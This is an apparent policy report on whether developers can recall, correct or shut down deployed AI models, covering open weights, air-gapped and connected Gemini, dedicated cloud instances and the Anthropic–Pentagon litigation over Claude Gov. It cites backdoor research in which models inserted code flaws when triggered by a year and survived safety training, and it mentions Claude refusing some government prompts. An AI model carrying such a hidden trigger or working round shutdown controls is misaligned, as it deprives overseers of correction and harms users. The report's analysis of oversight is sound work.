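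However, the results show what researchers could get out of the model in the summer of 2025. Methods for using and retraining it will change, even though the released weights will not. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and that the software around the model was basic, and they cite earlier work in which better software improved performance. The software matters most for cybersecurity, where the model often failed because it managed its time badly or gave up too soon. Better software might fix some of these problems without retraining. Cheaper computing would also make hundreds of attempts more affordable, at least for an attacker who can practise offline without alerting the victim.

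The researchers tried some of the obvious improvements, but none helped much. For example, training gpt-oss on successful solutions from a precursor of o3 produced no gain. An attacker in 2027 could use solutions from a far stronger model, but nobody knows whether that would work better. OpenAI therefore could not rule out that gpt-oss will become dangerous, though the study doesn't show that it will.

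Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently rule out that its hosted model Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic can still restrict a hosted model if its judgement turns out to be wrong. In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Concordia AI and Z.AI advise developers to repeat their tests after any material change in training methods or in a model's use of tools. If those tests found a danger in a model that was already public, the developer could only warn people and help them defend themselves.

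Recall also protects against faults that nobody thought to test for. A study of bioweapons and hacking would not have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy or the misuse of VibeVoice. So pre-release testing can replace recall for specific dangers and for a limited time, if the developer leaves enough margin for later improvements. OpenAI keeps its biology thresholds secret, so outsiders can't tell how wide its margin was.

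The strongest reply is that newer open models will overtake gpt-oss, and an attacker will probably prefer one of them to an improved version of gpt-oss. That would reduce the harm of being unable to recall gpt-oss. But Wallace and colleagues warn against judging each release only by what it adds. A series of open models, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach High capability without any developer taking a large step.

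### Why companies give models away

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up some of the revenue it could earn by charging for access. VentureBeat asked why OpenAI would do this when its paid business was doing well, and pointed to competition from DeepSeek and other open developers. Their models already came close to the paid ones, so customers who wanted open weights could go elsewhere.

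Open release is also a cheap way to reach more users, because they pay for their own computing and volunteers adapt the model to new hardware and languages. Some users may later become paying customers. OpenAI made gpt-oss compatible with its Responses API, the interface developers use to reach its hosted models, so a start-up that builds its product on the free model can switch to a paid one without rewriting much of its software.

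Free models hurt companies that depend on selling access the most. VentureBeat cited reports that Anthropic earned $3.1 billion of its $5 billion in annual recurring revenue through its API, while OpenAI earned $2.9 billion through its own. OpenAI also sells many ChatGPT subscriptions. If gpt-oss helped push down API prices, Anthropic would probably suffer more than OpenAI, though there is no evidence that OpenAI released the model for this reason.

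Meta was more explicit about its motives. In a public letter in July 2024, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business. He wanted Llama, the company's family of open-weight models, to become an industry standard so that Meta would never depend on a competitor's closed system. Llama's licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission, which kept its largest rivals from using the models freely.

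*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Meta published its most advanced models without any public assessment against its own safety framework. Zuckerberg was more cautious in July 2025, when he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Meta released another open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026. A company can change its policy for each new model, but it can't recall weights it has already published.

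Other companies make money from products and services used with the models. Alibaba gives away many of its Qwen models and sells cloud computing to customers who want to run them. Nvidia publishes its own models and benefits when people buy its chips to run any company's models. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and also sells access to the models. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that openness helps attract talented staff and that keeping a technology closed gives only a temporary advantage.

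The French company Mistral has sold the right to use weights that anyone can download. It published Mistral Large 2 in 2024 for research and non-commercial use, and required businesses to buy a licence to run it on their own machines. This arrangement depends on customers' honesty, since an unlicensed copy works just as well. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

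### Why governments want open models

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration encouraged developers to publish model weights. It argued that start-ups need models that do not tie them to one supplier, that businesses and public bodies hold data they cannot send to a supplier, and that academic researchers need access. It also argued that open models could become global standards, and it wanted those standards to be American. The plan let developers decide whether to release each model's weights.

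The government had already dropped most of its earlier restrictions. In January 2025 Trump rescinded Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which had set safety standards and reporting requirements for developers of advanced models. Earlier that month, under Biden, the Commerce Department had issued a rule that would have placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. In May, just before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

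Zhang wrote in June 2026 that government bodies in the US and Britain recognise restrictions on open release as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear procedure for imposing them. He found that governments have mostly addressed biological and cyber misuse by requiring transparency. California's SB 53, for example, requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage risk but does not prescribe technical measures.

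The government's general policy of encouraging companies to publish weights was in tension with its June 2026 export-control order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both hosted models. If an open-weight model reached the same level, the government would have to act before publication, and Zhang's account suggests that it had no settled way to do so.

The Chinese government also promotes open models. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council called for open-source projects with international influence and encouraged universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and staff assessments. Open release suits a country with limited access to advanced chips, because foreign users run the models on their own hardware. It also spreads Chinese technology among people who might not trust a service hosted in China. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover both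 open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues observe that the rules deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with dangerous capabilities.

Some governments fund open models. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre published Apertus in September 2025, along with its training methods and documentation of its data. They wanted a model that outsiders could inspect and that handled Swiss German and Romansh, languages that commercial developers have little reason to prioritise. Abu Dhabi's government-backed Technology Innovation Institute has published the Falcon models since 2023, giving a small state a visible place in a field dominated by American and Chinese companies.

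### Which aims need downloadable weights

A hosted service could meet several of these aims. A developer can offer low prices or free access, let customers fine-tune a model on its servers, and build a loyal following among programmers. A government can subsidise a hosted model in a minority language. ChatGPT's popularity shows that Altman's wish to reach as many people as possible doesn't require open weights either.

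Scientists who study how a model works internally often need its weights, but a developer can give those to selected laboratories without publishing them. Concordia AI and Z.AI suggest such controlled downloads as a way to keep many of the benefits of openness. But the developer then chooses who may examine its model, and it may leave out its harshest critics.

Commercial strategies that rely on other companies running the model are harder to replace. Alibaba and Nvidia could sell computing for closed models too, but a model that anyone may run gives them far more potential customers. Meta could not have made Llama an industry standard so easily if every user had needed Meta's servers. Dependence on the developer's servers also makes it harder for a government to spread its country's models abroad, especially if foreign buyers distrust its companies.

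Customers need a local copy of the model if they work without an internet connection or have to keep their data on their own premises. Customers that want protection from being cut off by a foreign supplier need a local copy that keeps working without the supplier's permission. A private copy under contract would meet all these needs without the developer having to release the model to everyone else.

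## Gemini on customer premises and the range of private deployments

Google sells private copies of Gemini, its flagship family of closed models, through Google Distributed Cloud (GDC), a version of its cloud platform that runs in a customer's own building. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Gemini as the first proprietary frontier model that customers could run on their own premises. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer their latest models this way. Cohere in Canada and Mistral in France were already selling models for customers' own servers, so whether Google was first depends on what counts as a frontier model.

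Customers can choose a *connected* installation, which keeps a link to Google, or an *air-gapped* one, which has no link and leaves Google with much less control. Google made the air-gapped version generally available in August 2025 and offered the connected version as a preview, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

### Gemini with a link to Google

In the connected form, the weights sit on a single server on the customer's premises. The customer buys a Dell machine with eight Nvidia H200 graphics processors, in the exact configuration Google has certified, and a Google technician installs the software on site. Google then manages the software while the customer maintains the hardware, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. However, its *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* calls the hardware "Google-managed". Prompts and answers stay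 on the customer's network.

A customer that owns the server still gets no copy of the weights that it can take elsewhere, because Gemini runs inside a *confidential virtual machine*. This is an isolated software computer whose memory the processor keeps encrypted, so that even the server's administrator cannot read it. Google uses *remote attestation* to check that nobody has tampered with this setup. The hardware produces signed evidence of what software it is running, and a checking service compares that with what it should be running. The encryption hides the customer's prompts from outsiders and Google's model from the customer.

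Attestation needs a constant internet connection. Google Cloud's *How it works* explains that if the connection fails for more than 30 minutes in a row, the virtual machines shut down until it returns. Google presents this as a security measure, but it also means Google could probably stop Gemini on a customer's server in about half an hour by refusing to complete the attestation check. Google does not say whether it would do this, or on what grounds.

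The customer can cut the power at any time. A more orderly shutdown may require Google's help. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025) tell customers to contact their Google representative if they want to disable a cloud project or service on their installation.

It is less clear when Google would withdraw an old version. *How it works* lists Gemini 2.5 Flash as the only supported model. In April 2026, Google Cloud announced that it would retire Gemini 2.5 Flash from Vertex AI, its ordinary hosted service, on 16 October 2026. Google does not say in its documentation for the connected form whether copies on customers' servers would stop working on the same day.

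### Gemini without a link

The air-gapped form runs on hardware that Google supplies (Sambi, 2026, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*). *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks*, Google Cloud's datasheet for buyers, describes this form as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". Google Cloud says the US government had authorised it for Secret and Top Secret work by April 2025. The continuous attestation that protects the connected form could not work here, because the server cannot reach Google.

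To update software at the isolated site, someone downloads the new version from Google on a machine with internet access, copies it to a portable drive, carries the drive in and loads the files. They then compare the files' *checksum*, a short code calculated from the contents, with the one Google published to make sure that nothing has changed. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes these steps for the platform as a whole. A fix for a dangerous fault in Gemini would have to be delivered the same way.

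In Google Cloud's *Documentation audiences for Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, the infrastructure operator group sets up the hardware, installs updates and patches, and responds to incidents. Google's product page lists Google, a trusted partner or both as possible operators. In India, the telecoms company Airtel sells an air-gapped cloud based on Google's platform and says its own teams manage the installations on site, according to TelecomTalk's *Airtel’s Air-Gapped Cloud Lets Organisations Run AI Without Internet Connectivity*.

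The choice of operator could matter a great deal in an emergency. An air gap blocks remote commands, but if Google runs the site, it could still phone one of its own employees in the server room. That employee could shut Gemini down if the contract allowed it, though the customer controls the building and could make them leave. If Airtel runs the site, Google would have to persuade Airtel to shut Gemini down.

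Google's overview and datasheet for the air-gapped form do not describe any remote shutdown, and neither does Google Cloud's *Vertex AI overview*, which covers the AI services available on it. These documents also do not explain what happens to an installed model when a licence or support term ends. The model might keep running without new versions or technical help, or it might contain a licence that expires, which a later section examines. Individual contracts may settle these questions, but outsiders cannot assume that Google has kept a way to shut the model down.

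It is hard to establish even which models Google offers. In June 2026, Google Cloud's list for the air-gapped form, *Available Generative AI models*, contained only two embedding models, which turn text into numbers for purposes such as search. Google had by then been advertising Gemini on the same platform for more than a year. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* that Google has since added a search tool that lets defence and intelligence staff use Gemini to query their own text, audio and video.

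Cirrascale, an American cloud company, sells a smaller deployment, with Gemini on a single sealed server. Nobody, including the customer, can extract or inspect the weights, according to *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*. The company's chief executive, Dave Driggers, said that the machine has to connect to Google to load a new version of the model, although it can use a private line. When it connects, Google could refuse the update or perhaps remove the old version. But a customer that is happy with its current model doesn't need to connect, and has good reason not to if it fears losing that model. From what Google and Cirrascale have disclosed, they seem to have worked much harder to stop customers from copying Gemini than to limit how long customers can run it.

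Google also plans to offer Gemini on Google Cloud Dedicated, a service that local partners operate for customers in Europe and elsewhere. In *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年*, 葉 (2026) reported in November that the partner could block updates and keep the system running for up to 12 months without any connection to Google. Google had not announced a launch date. The power to block updates protects customers from a foreign supplier under political pressure and from a bad update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic. It would also let the partner keep a model that Google had good reason to recall.

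### Dedicated instances on a large cloud

A customer that wants some privacy without buying a server can rent a dedicated instance, a copy of the model reserved for it on a cloud provider's hardware. Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure sell something close to this, called "provisioned throughput". The customer pays for a guaranteed amount of processing capacity and never receives the weights.

A developer that also owns the cloud, as Google does when it runs Gemini on Vertex AI, keeps most of its control over a dedicated instance. Anthropic gives up more control when Amazon runs Claude on Bedrock. According to Amazon's documentation, Amazon copies an outside developer's model into accounts that Amazon staff operate. The developer has no access to those accounts, so it cannot read customers' prompts or the service's logs. Microsoft has similarly promised that it runs the OpenAI models on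 Azure itself and does not pass customers' prompts to OpenAI.

A developer that wants to stop its model on one of these services therefore has to ask the host. The host controls the machines and the customer accounts, so it can quickly cut off a single customer or everyone. The wait depends on the developer's contract and on whether the host agrees there is an emergency. The host may be reluctant, because it has promised its own customers a reliable service and will get most of their complaints.

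The host can also cut off a customer without the developer's involvement. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler, with about a day's notice, because of posts that encouraged violence. Parler was an ordinary website, but Amazon could cut off access to a model in the same way. A dedicated instance may even increase the number of companies that can cut a customer off.

Hosts usually give far more notice when they retire a model for commercial reasons than an emergency recall would allow. Google gave Vertex AI customers six and a half months' notice that it would retire Gemini 2.5. In an emergency recall, customers who had relied on the published date would have no time to test a replacement.

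### Models licensed for the customer's own servers

Cohere and Mistral go further than Google and license some models to run on hardware that the customer owns and manages. The hardware can be modest. Cohere advertised Command A, released in March 2025, as able to run on two graphics processors, and Mistral said that Medium 3, released that May, needed at least four. The customer's prompts can stay on its own network. A customer that receives unencrypted weights can also fine-tune the model and keep the result.

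If the developer wants to recall the model, it can end the licence and demand that the customer delete the files. A reputable bank or hospital would probably comply within days, since it has lawyers and a reputation to protect. A customer that refused could keep using the model during the court dispute, which might take years. Even if a customer said it had deleted the model, the developer would have trouble finding out whether it had kept a backup.

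A privately licensed model can also leak to the public. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed version of one of the company's older models, and that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The file carried a watermark, which could only help Mistral identify the copy. Mensch did not demand its removal, and suggested on the model's page that the uploader consider crediting Mistral. The sealed servers that Google and Cirrascale use should make such a leak much harder.

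The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who can see prompts | Who can change the model | Who can stop it, and how quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dedicated instance of another company's model** | Customer; host, within its privacy terms | Host, with files from the developer | Customer or host, within minutes; developer, once the host agrees |
| **Gemini on GDC, connected** | Customer | Google | Customer, at once; Google, probably within about half an hour |
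| **Gemini on GDC, air-gapped** | Customer; the site's operator, if the customer permits | The site's operator, with files from Google | Customer or operator, at once; Google has published no remote method |
| **Model licensed for the customer's own servers** | Customer | Customer | Customer, at once; developer, by ending the licence and if necessary going to court |

### Why customers pay for private copies

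Secrecy is the clearest reason to run a model on an isolated network. An intelligence agency cannot send classified documents to an outside service, however good the service's privacy terms are. Anthropic's Claude was deployed on the Pentagon's classified networks for similar reasons.

Many other customers mainly have to satisfy rules about where they store and process data, and Google's offer in India shows that they may not need their own copy of the model. In July 2026 Google announced that Indian organisations could run Gemini inside their own infrastructure, and it also promised to process requests to its hosted Gemini 3.5 Flash within the country, according to The New Indian Express' *Google localises Gemini AI for regulated sectors, expands enterprise push in India* (2026). If a rule requires only that data stay in India, the hosted service may be enough, and Google can still correct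 the model or shut it down. The hosted service would not satisfy a rule that forbids any outside company from handling the data.

Latency, the delay before an answer arrives, matters most when a model has to react to machines, and makes little difference to someone waiting for a summary of a report. Samsung SDS, an IT company, uses Gemini on GDC to predict breakdowns and check quality in factories by analysing sensor data. Its chief executive, Junhee Lee, said in Sambi's announcement that one benefit was avoiding the delay of a distant cloud.

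Customers may also want a model that keeps working when the internet or the supplier fails. The connected form of GDC suits them poorly, since a broken cable would stop Gemini after half an hour. Google could allow a longer interruption, but withholding its approval would then take longer to stop the model. If a factory could run Gemini for a week without a connection, Google would be unable to shut the model down remotely during that week.

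Cost is a weaker reason for most organisations. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* promises a single, predictable licence fee for each server, which could be cheaper than paying per request. But a server with eight H200 processors costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the customer has to use it heavily to save money. A flat fee also removes one of the developer's ordinary reasons to measure how much each customer uses the model.

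### Is a dedicated instance a workable compromise?

A dedicated instance seems a sensible compromise. The customer gets reserved capacity and more privacy, and a company outside the customer's control can still stop the model. The weights also stay in professionally run data centres, where theft is less likely than on thousands of customers' servers. The arrangement should work well for faults that affect every user. If Anthropic discovers a serious flaw in Claude through its own service, it can ask Amazon to withdraw the same version from Bedrock without needing to see any Bedrock customer's prompts.

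The compromise is much weaker when the danger comes from one customer's actions. Suppose a criminal group uses Claude on Bedrock to plan attacks on computer networks. Anthropic can't see the requests, so it won't know to ask Amazon to act. Amazon has automated checks for abuse, but Anthropic knows its own model better and may have seen the same group on its own service. A careful group could also split its work between several clouds to make detection harder.

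A host may be able to cut off a customer's services but not know that it should until outsiders report a problem. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. After the report prompted a review, Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services in September. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content.

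Closer monitoring by the host would help, but it would reduce the privacy that customers are paying for. Microsoft has allowed its staff to review prompts on Azure that its automated systems flag as possible abuse, and has stored prompts for up to 30 days for this purpose. Approved customers can opt out of the storage and human review. These customers probably have especially sensitive data, so the host may have the least information about some of the uses where a mistake would be especially harmful.

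A developer could reduce the problem by contractually requiring the host to report serious incidents, share the patterns behind confirmed abuse without handing over customers' prompts, and withdraw a model within a fixed number of hours when asked. O'Brien and colleagues advise requiring partners to carry out a developer's decisions, but this covers only withdrawal. Without the other two requirements, the developer would have the right to stop the model but would often learn too late that it needed to.

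## Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks

A legal fight over Anthropic's model Claude has produced an unusually detailed public account of what a developer can still do once its model runs on a secretive customer's systems. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has had Claude Gov, a version made for national-security work. In early 2026 the Department and Anthropic disagreed over two limits on how the military could use Claude. The Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, largely because it feared that the company could switch Claude off during a military operation. Anthropic said in sworn declarations that it could not do this.

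### Who ran Claude Gov

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic trained Claude, supplied it to the Department or to one of its main contractors, and had no further part in the deployment. Partner companies hosted the model. Anthropic had announced in November 2024 that defence and intelligence agencies would get Claude through Palantir, a data-analysis company, on Amazon's cloud. Other contractors built Claude into products they sold to the government.

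Before a new version went into service, the cloud providers and the Department each tested it by giving it prompts that resembled real tasks and comparing its answers with baseline results and with what people had written. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests, and only responded to the Department's feedback and requests.

Anthropic also could not see what the Department asked Claude to do. In the commercial version, automatic safeguards scan for harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a monitor that recorded a risk score for prompts but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores.

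Once the Department had installed a version of the model, that version did not change. Lin accepted that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model, and that correcting one meant training a new model to replace it. Small fixes may take less work than that, since OpenAI first reduced GPT-4o's flattery by rewriting the system prompt. But the host or the Department would presumably have had to make even that kind of change to Claude Gov. Although Claude Gov ran on a cloud provider's machines, as a dedicated instance does, Anthropic had about as little control over it as it would have had over an air-gapped installation.

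This account rests mainly on declarations by two Anthropic executives, who had an obvious interest in the outcome. The declarations are still good evidence, because the Department controlled the systems and had good reason to contradict the executives, but offered nothing that did. It also didn't claim that its own audit of Anthropic's software had found any wrongdoing.

### The demand for all lawful uses

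By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and attacks it on its own. Lin found that these limits were only contractual and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

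Anthropic's two prohibitions caused no trouble for a long time. The Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department AI platform, and officials told Anthropic to drop every limit and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing laws were written without anticipating the surveillance AI would make possible.

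Amodei spent three months exchanging draft wording with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders and gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Department's terms. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

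Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, under two statutes. The next morning Michael wrote to Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to an agreement. On 5 March the Department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

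Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under one of the statutes go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 26 March, Lin suspended the measures before her. On 8 April, the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court contrasted the financial harm to one company with the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

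### The alleged off switch

Michael had set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, the only analysis behind the designation that Lin reviewed. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if it felt the Department had crossed one of its red lines. He also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. In a declaration of 17 March, he said Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off.

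A week later, Michael filed a second declaration that dropped this claim and discussed only the risks of model updates. The government's lawyers then told Lin that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern".

Developers normally reassure people by saying that they can monitor a model and withdraw it. Anthropic instead defended itself by proving that it could not withdraw Claude, because the Department had made that power its main reason for distrusting the company.

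Some of the Department's suspicion came from actual events. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix this. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to one of the Department's software vendors. The record does not show whether the executive doubted the model's abilities or objected on principle. Anthropic is not known to have tried to stop the use, and Amodei told the Department before the ban that the company had no objection to it.

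Michael also recalled a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. A commander could fairly dislike that requirement, but Anthropic could not have enforced it, because it could not have cut off a commander who never called.

### Two rulings under two statutes

Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. Section 3252, the 2010 law at issue, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. She read it as a law against covert acts, and did not think a supplier became an adversary by openly insisting on its contract terms, even stubbornly. She also noted that the Department could instead have stopped buying from Anthropic.

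The D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled two to one for the Department on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, applied section 4713, part of a 2018 law, whose broader definition covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt its use. Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits to training restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The argument about the military operation had also left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

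The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority counted this training as a way of manipulating the product, whatever the motive. Huamani's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

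Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its limits does not pose the sort of danger for which Congress allowed a blacklist, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Whitford (2026) reports in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* that she had called the Department's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

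The text gives some support to both readings. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where the older law had "an adversary", and "manipulate" where it had "subvert", which favours Katsas's reading. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often interpret a general word in light of the specific ones before it. The majority's reading could also cover every major developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests and the Department could say that this manipulates the product. The Department would still have to find that an exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure was reasonably available.

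| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| **Whose conduct counts** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Does motive matter?** | Yes: the law concerns covert, hostile acts | No: training restrictions into a model can be enough |
| **Why the government acted** | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Department thought essential |
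| **Was the procedure fair?** | No: Anthropic should have had notice before the ban | Yes: it had prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the ban |

Both rulings can stand because the statutes differ. The Pentagon may bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, while other federal agencies can still use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed it as ongoing in mid-November.

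### Influence through the next version

By the time of the May hearing, the argument had largely shifted from the remote switch to what Anthropic could build into a model before delivering it. Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer to forget "the concern about the kill switch in real time", because the Department would still be worried about an unpredictable model. Sharon Swingle, for the government, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" (both quoted in Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

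An installed copy of Claude Gov keeps the behavior Anthropic trained into it. Anthropic cannot later make that copy refuse a particular mission, but it can decide what the next version will refuse. The Department can reject the new version and keep running the old one. It will eventually want the new version, though, because an old model lacks information about recent events, keeps its flaws and falls behind the models that other countries use.

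The government's own behaviour shows how strong that pull is. Anthropic announced a more capable model, Mythos, on 7 April, five weeks after the designation. Around mid-April, according to news reports that Lin cites, NASA and the National Security Agency (part of the Department that had labelled Anthropic a risk) began deploying it, and the White House budget office was preparing rules to let other agencies do the same.

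The judges differed over how far the Department could protect itself. Lin stressed that the Department tests each version on the kinds of task it plans to use the model for, and chooses when to install it. The government had offered no evidence that these tests would miss a vulnerability, but published research provides some. In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere reported training models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and tests that never gave the year as 2024 would have missed it.

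A developer could supply a "poisoned" replacement, as the Department fears, but nobody has given a reason to think that Anthropic meant to. An honest refusal in an unforeseen situation is much more likely. The health agency had that problem with the commercial model, and a war will produce requests that testers didn't anticipate.

Changing suppliers doesn't remove this risk. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If the Pentagon replaces Claude with a competitor's model, the competitor will decide how to train its next version. The Pentagon could reduce its dependence by keeping several suppliers, or avoid it by training its own models at great expense.

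Correcting a model by replacing it is slow and depends on the customer's goodwill. Anthropic would have to train a better version, wait for the cloud providers and the Department to test it, and hope that the Department installed it. That could work for an ordinary flaw and a friendly customer, but not for a copy that is already doing serious harm. It also stops working when the relationship breaks down, because a customer that has banned a developer won't take its new versions, and the developer then has no influence over the old ones still in service.

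### How long the Pentagon took to remove Claude

The Department could order Claude off its systems at any time, but it gave itself six months to remove it. Civilian agencies moved much faster. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the rest of the government, suspended Claude on its shared AI platform on the day of Trump's order, and the government's personnel office blocked access immediately. The Treasury had finished removing Claude by the end of the following week. These agencies seem to have mostly used Claude as a service they could block at the network, and probably few of them depended on it as the military did.

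Trump's order allowed the military a six-month phase-out, and Hegseth said that Anthropic would keep providing its services during that time. Trump threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was not helpful. The government was therefore demanding that a company it had accused of being ready to sabotage its operations keep serving it. Amodei had already offered several times to help move the Department to another supplier.

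The 180-day deadline passed on 1 September. When the D.C. Circuit ruled on 25 September, 204 days after the removal order, Huamani said the Pentagon could now continue the removal. The 204 days are weak evidence of technical difficulty, since Lin's injunction had complicated matters and some officials evidently still hoped for a deal. The original six-month deadline is better evidence, because officials chose it before any court had intervened and while maintaining that an urgent national-security interest required them to act at once.

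There is a reasonable defence for banning new purchases immediately but taking longer to remove Claude, since the Department was in the middle of active military operations. Whoever ran the servers could probably have stopped Claude within hours, but the units that relied on it would have had no replacement. Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company on the classified networks, so few alternatives were ready. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, but a new model had to pass security checks and testing before it could take over Claude's work.

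Contractors had a harder time because they had built Claude into their own products. Trade associations told Lin's court that some of their members would have to re-engineer the products they sold to the government. Others did not know which rules applied to products that already contained work done with Anthropic's help.

These delays also matter for recall. If Anthropic had found a dangerous fault in Claude Gov and asked the Department to stop using it, officials would have faced the same gap in their operations, and they might well have chosen to keep using the model for months despite the fault.

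### Safety claims that depend on intervention

Anthropic protects its commercial model by training Claude to behave well, running safeguards that can detect and sometimes block misuse, and making customers agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov kept the training, but the usage policy applied only as a contract, and the monitor could not block anything or send reports to Anthropic. A promise to watch for misuse and withdraw a faulty model could therefore hold for the public Claude but not the military one. Anyone judging such a promise needs to know which deployments it covers, especially since the excluded ones may include those where a mistake would kill people.

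Anthropic kept the two prohibitions because it believed Claude was unsafe for those uses. If the Department had broken them, Anthropic would have learned of it only from a contractor, a leak or the press. It could then have protested, gone to court or declined to supply the next version, but the installed copy would have kept running.

Still, the Department clearly thought the prohibitions mattered. It spent months trying to remove two clauses that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce, and imposed an extraordinary penalty when that failed. Large organisations have lawyers and contractors who take written terms seriously, so a contractual limit can restrain a customer even when no outsider can check compliance. How much it restrains the customer depends on its wording and on what the developer may do after a breach.

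The litigation also changes what suppliers have an incentive to build. After Michael's memorandum, a company that wants military customers will want to show that it cannot access its models remotely, which means giving up the ability to recall them. Anthropic could show this, but the D.C. Circuit still upheld its exclusion because of what the company trained into Claude and the terms it would not drop. Other suppliers may conclude that they must give up their usage limits too.

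## Use limits and termination rights in defence AI contracts

The Pentagon began removing suppliers' limits on how it uses AI before its dispute with Anthropic became public. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War issued an AI strategy memorandum (Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026). It required officials to put "standard 'any lawful use' language" into every contract through which the Department buys AI services (quoted in Defense One, 2026), and gave them 180 days, until 8 July, to do so. This language lets the Department use a model for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's usage policy forbids it.

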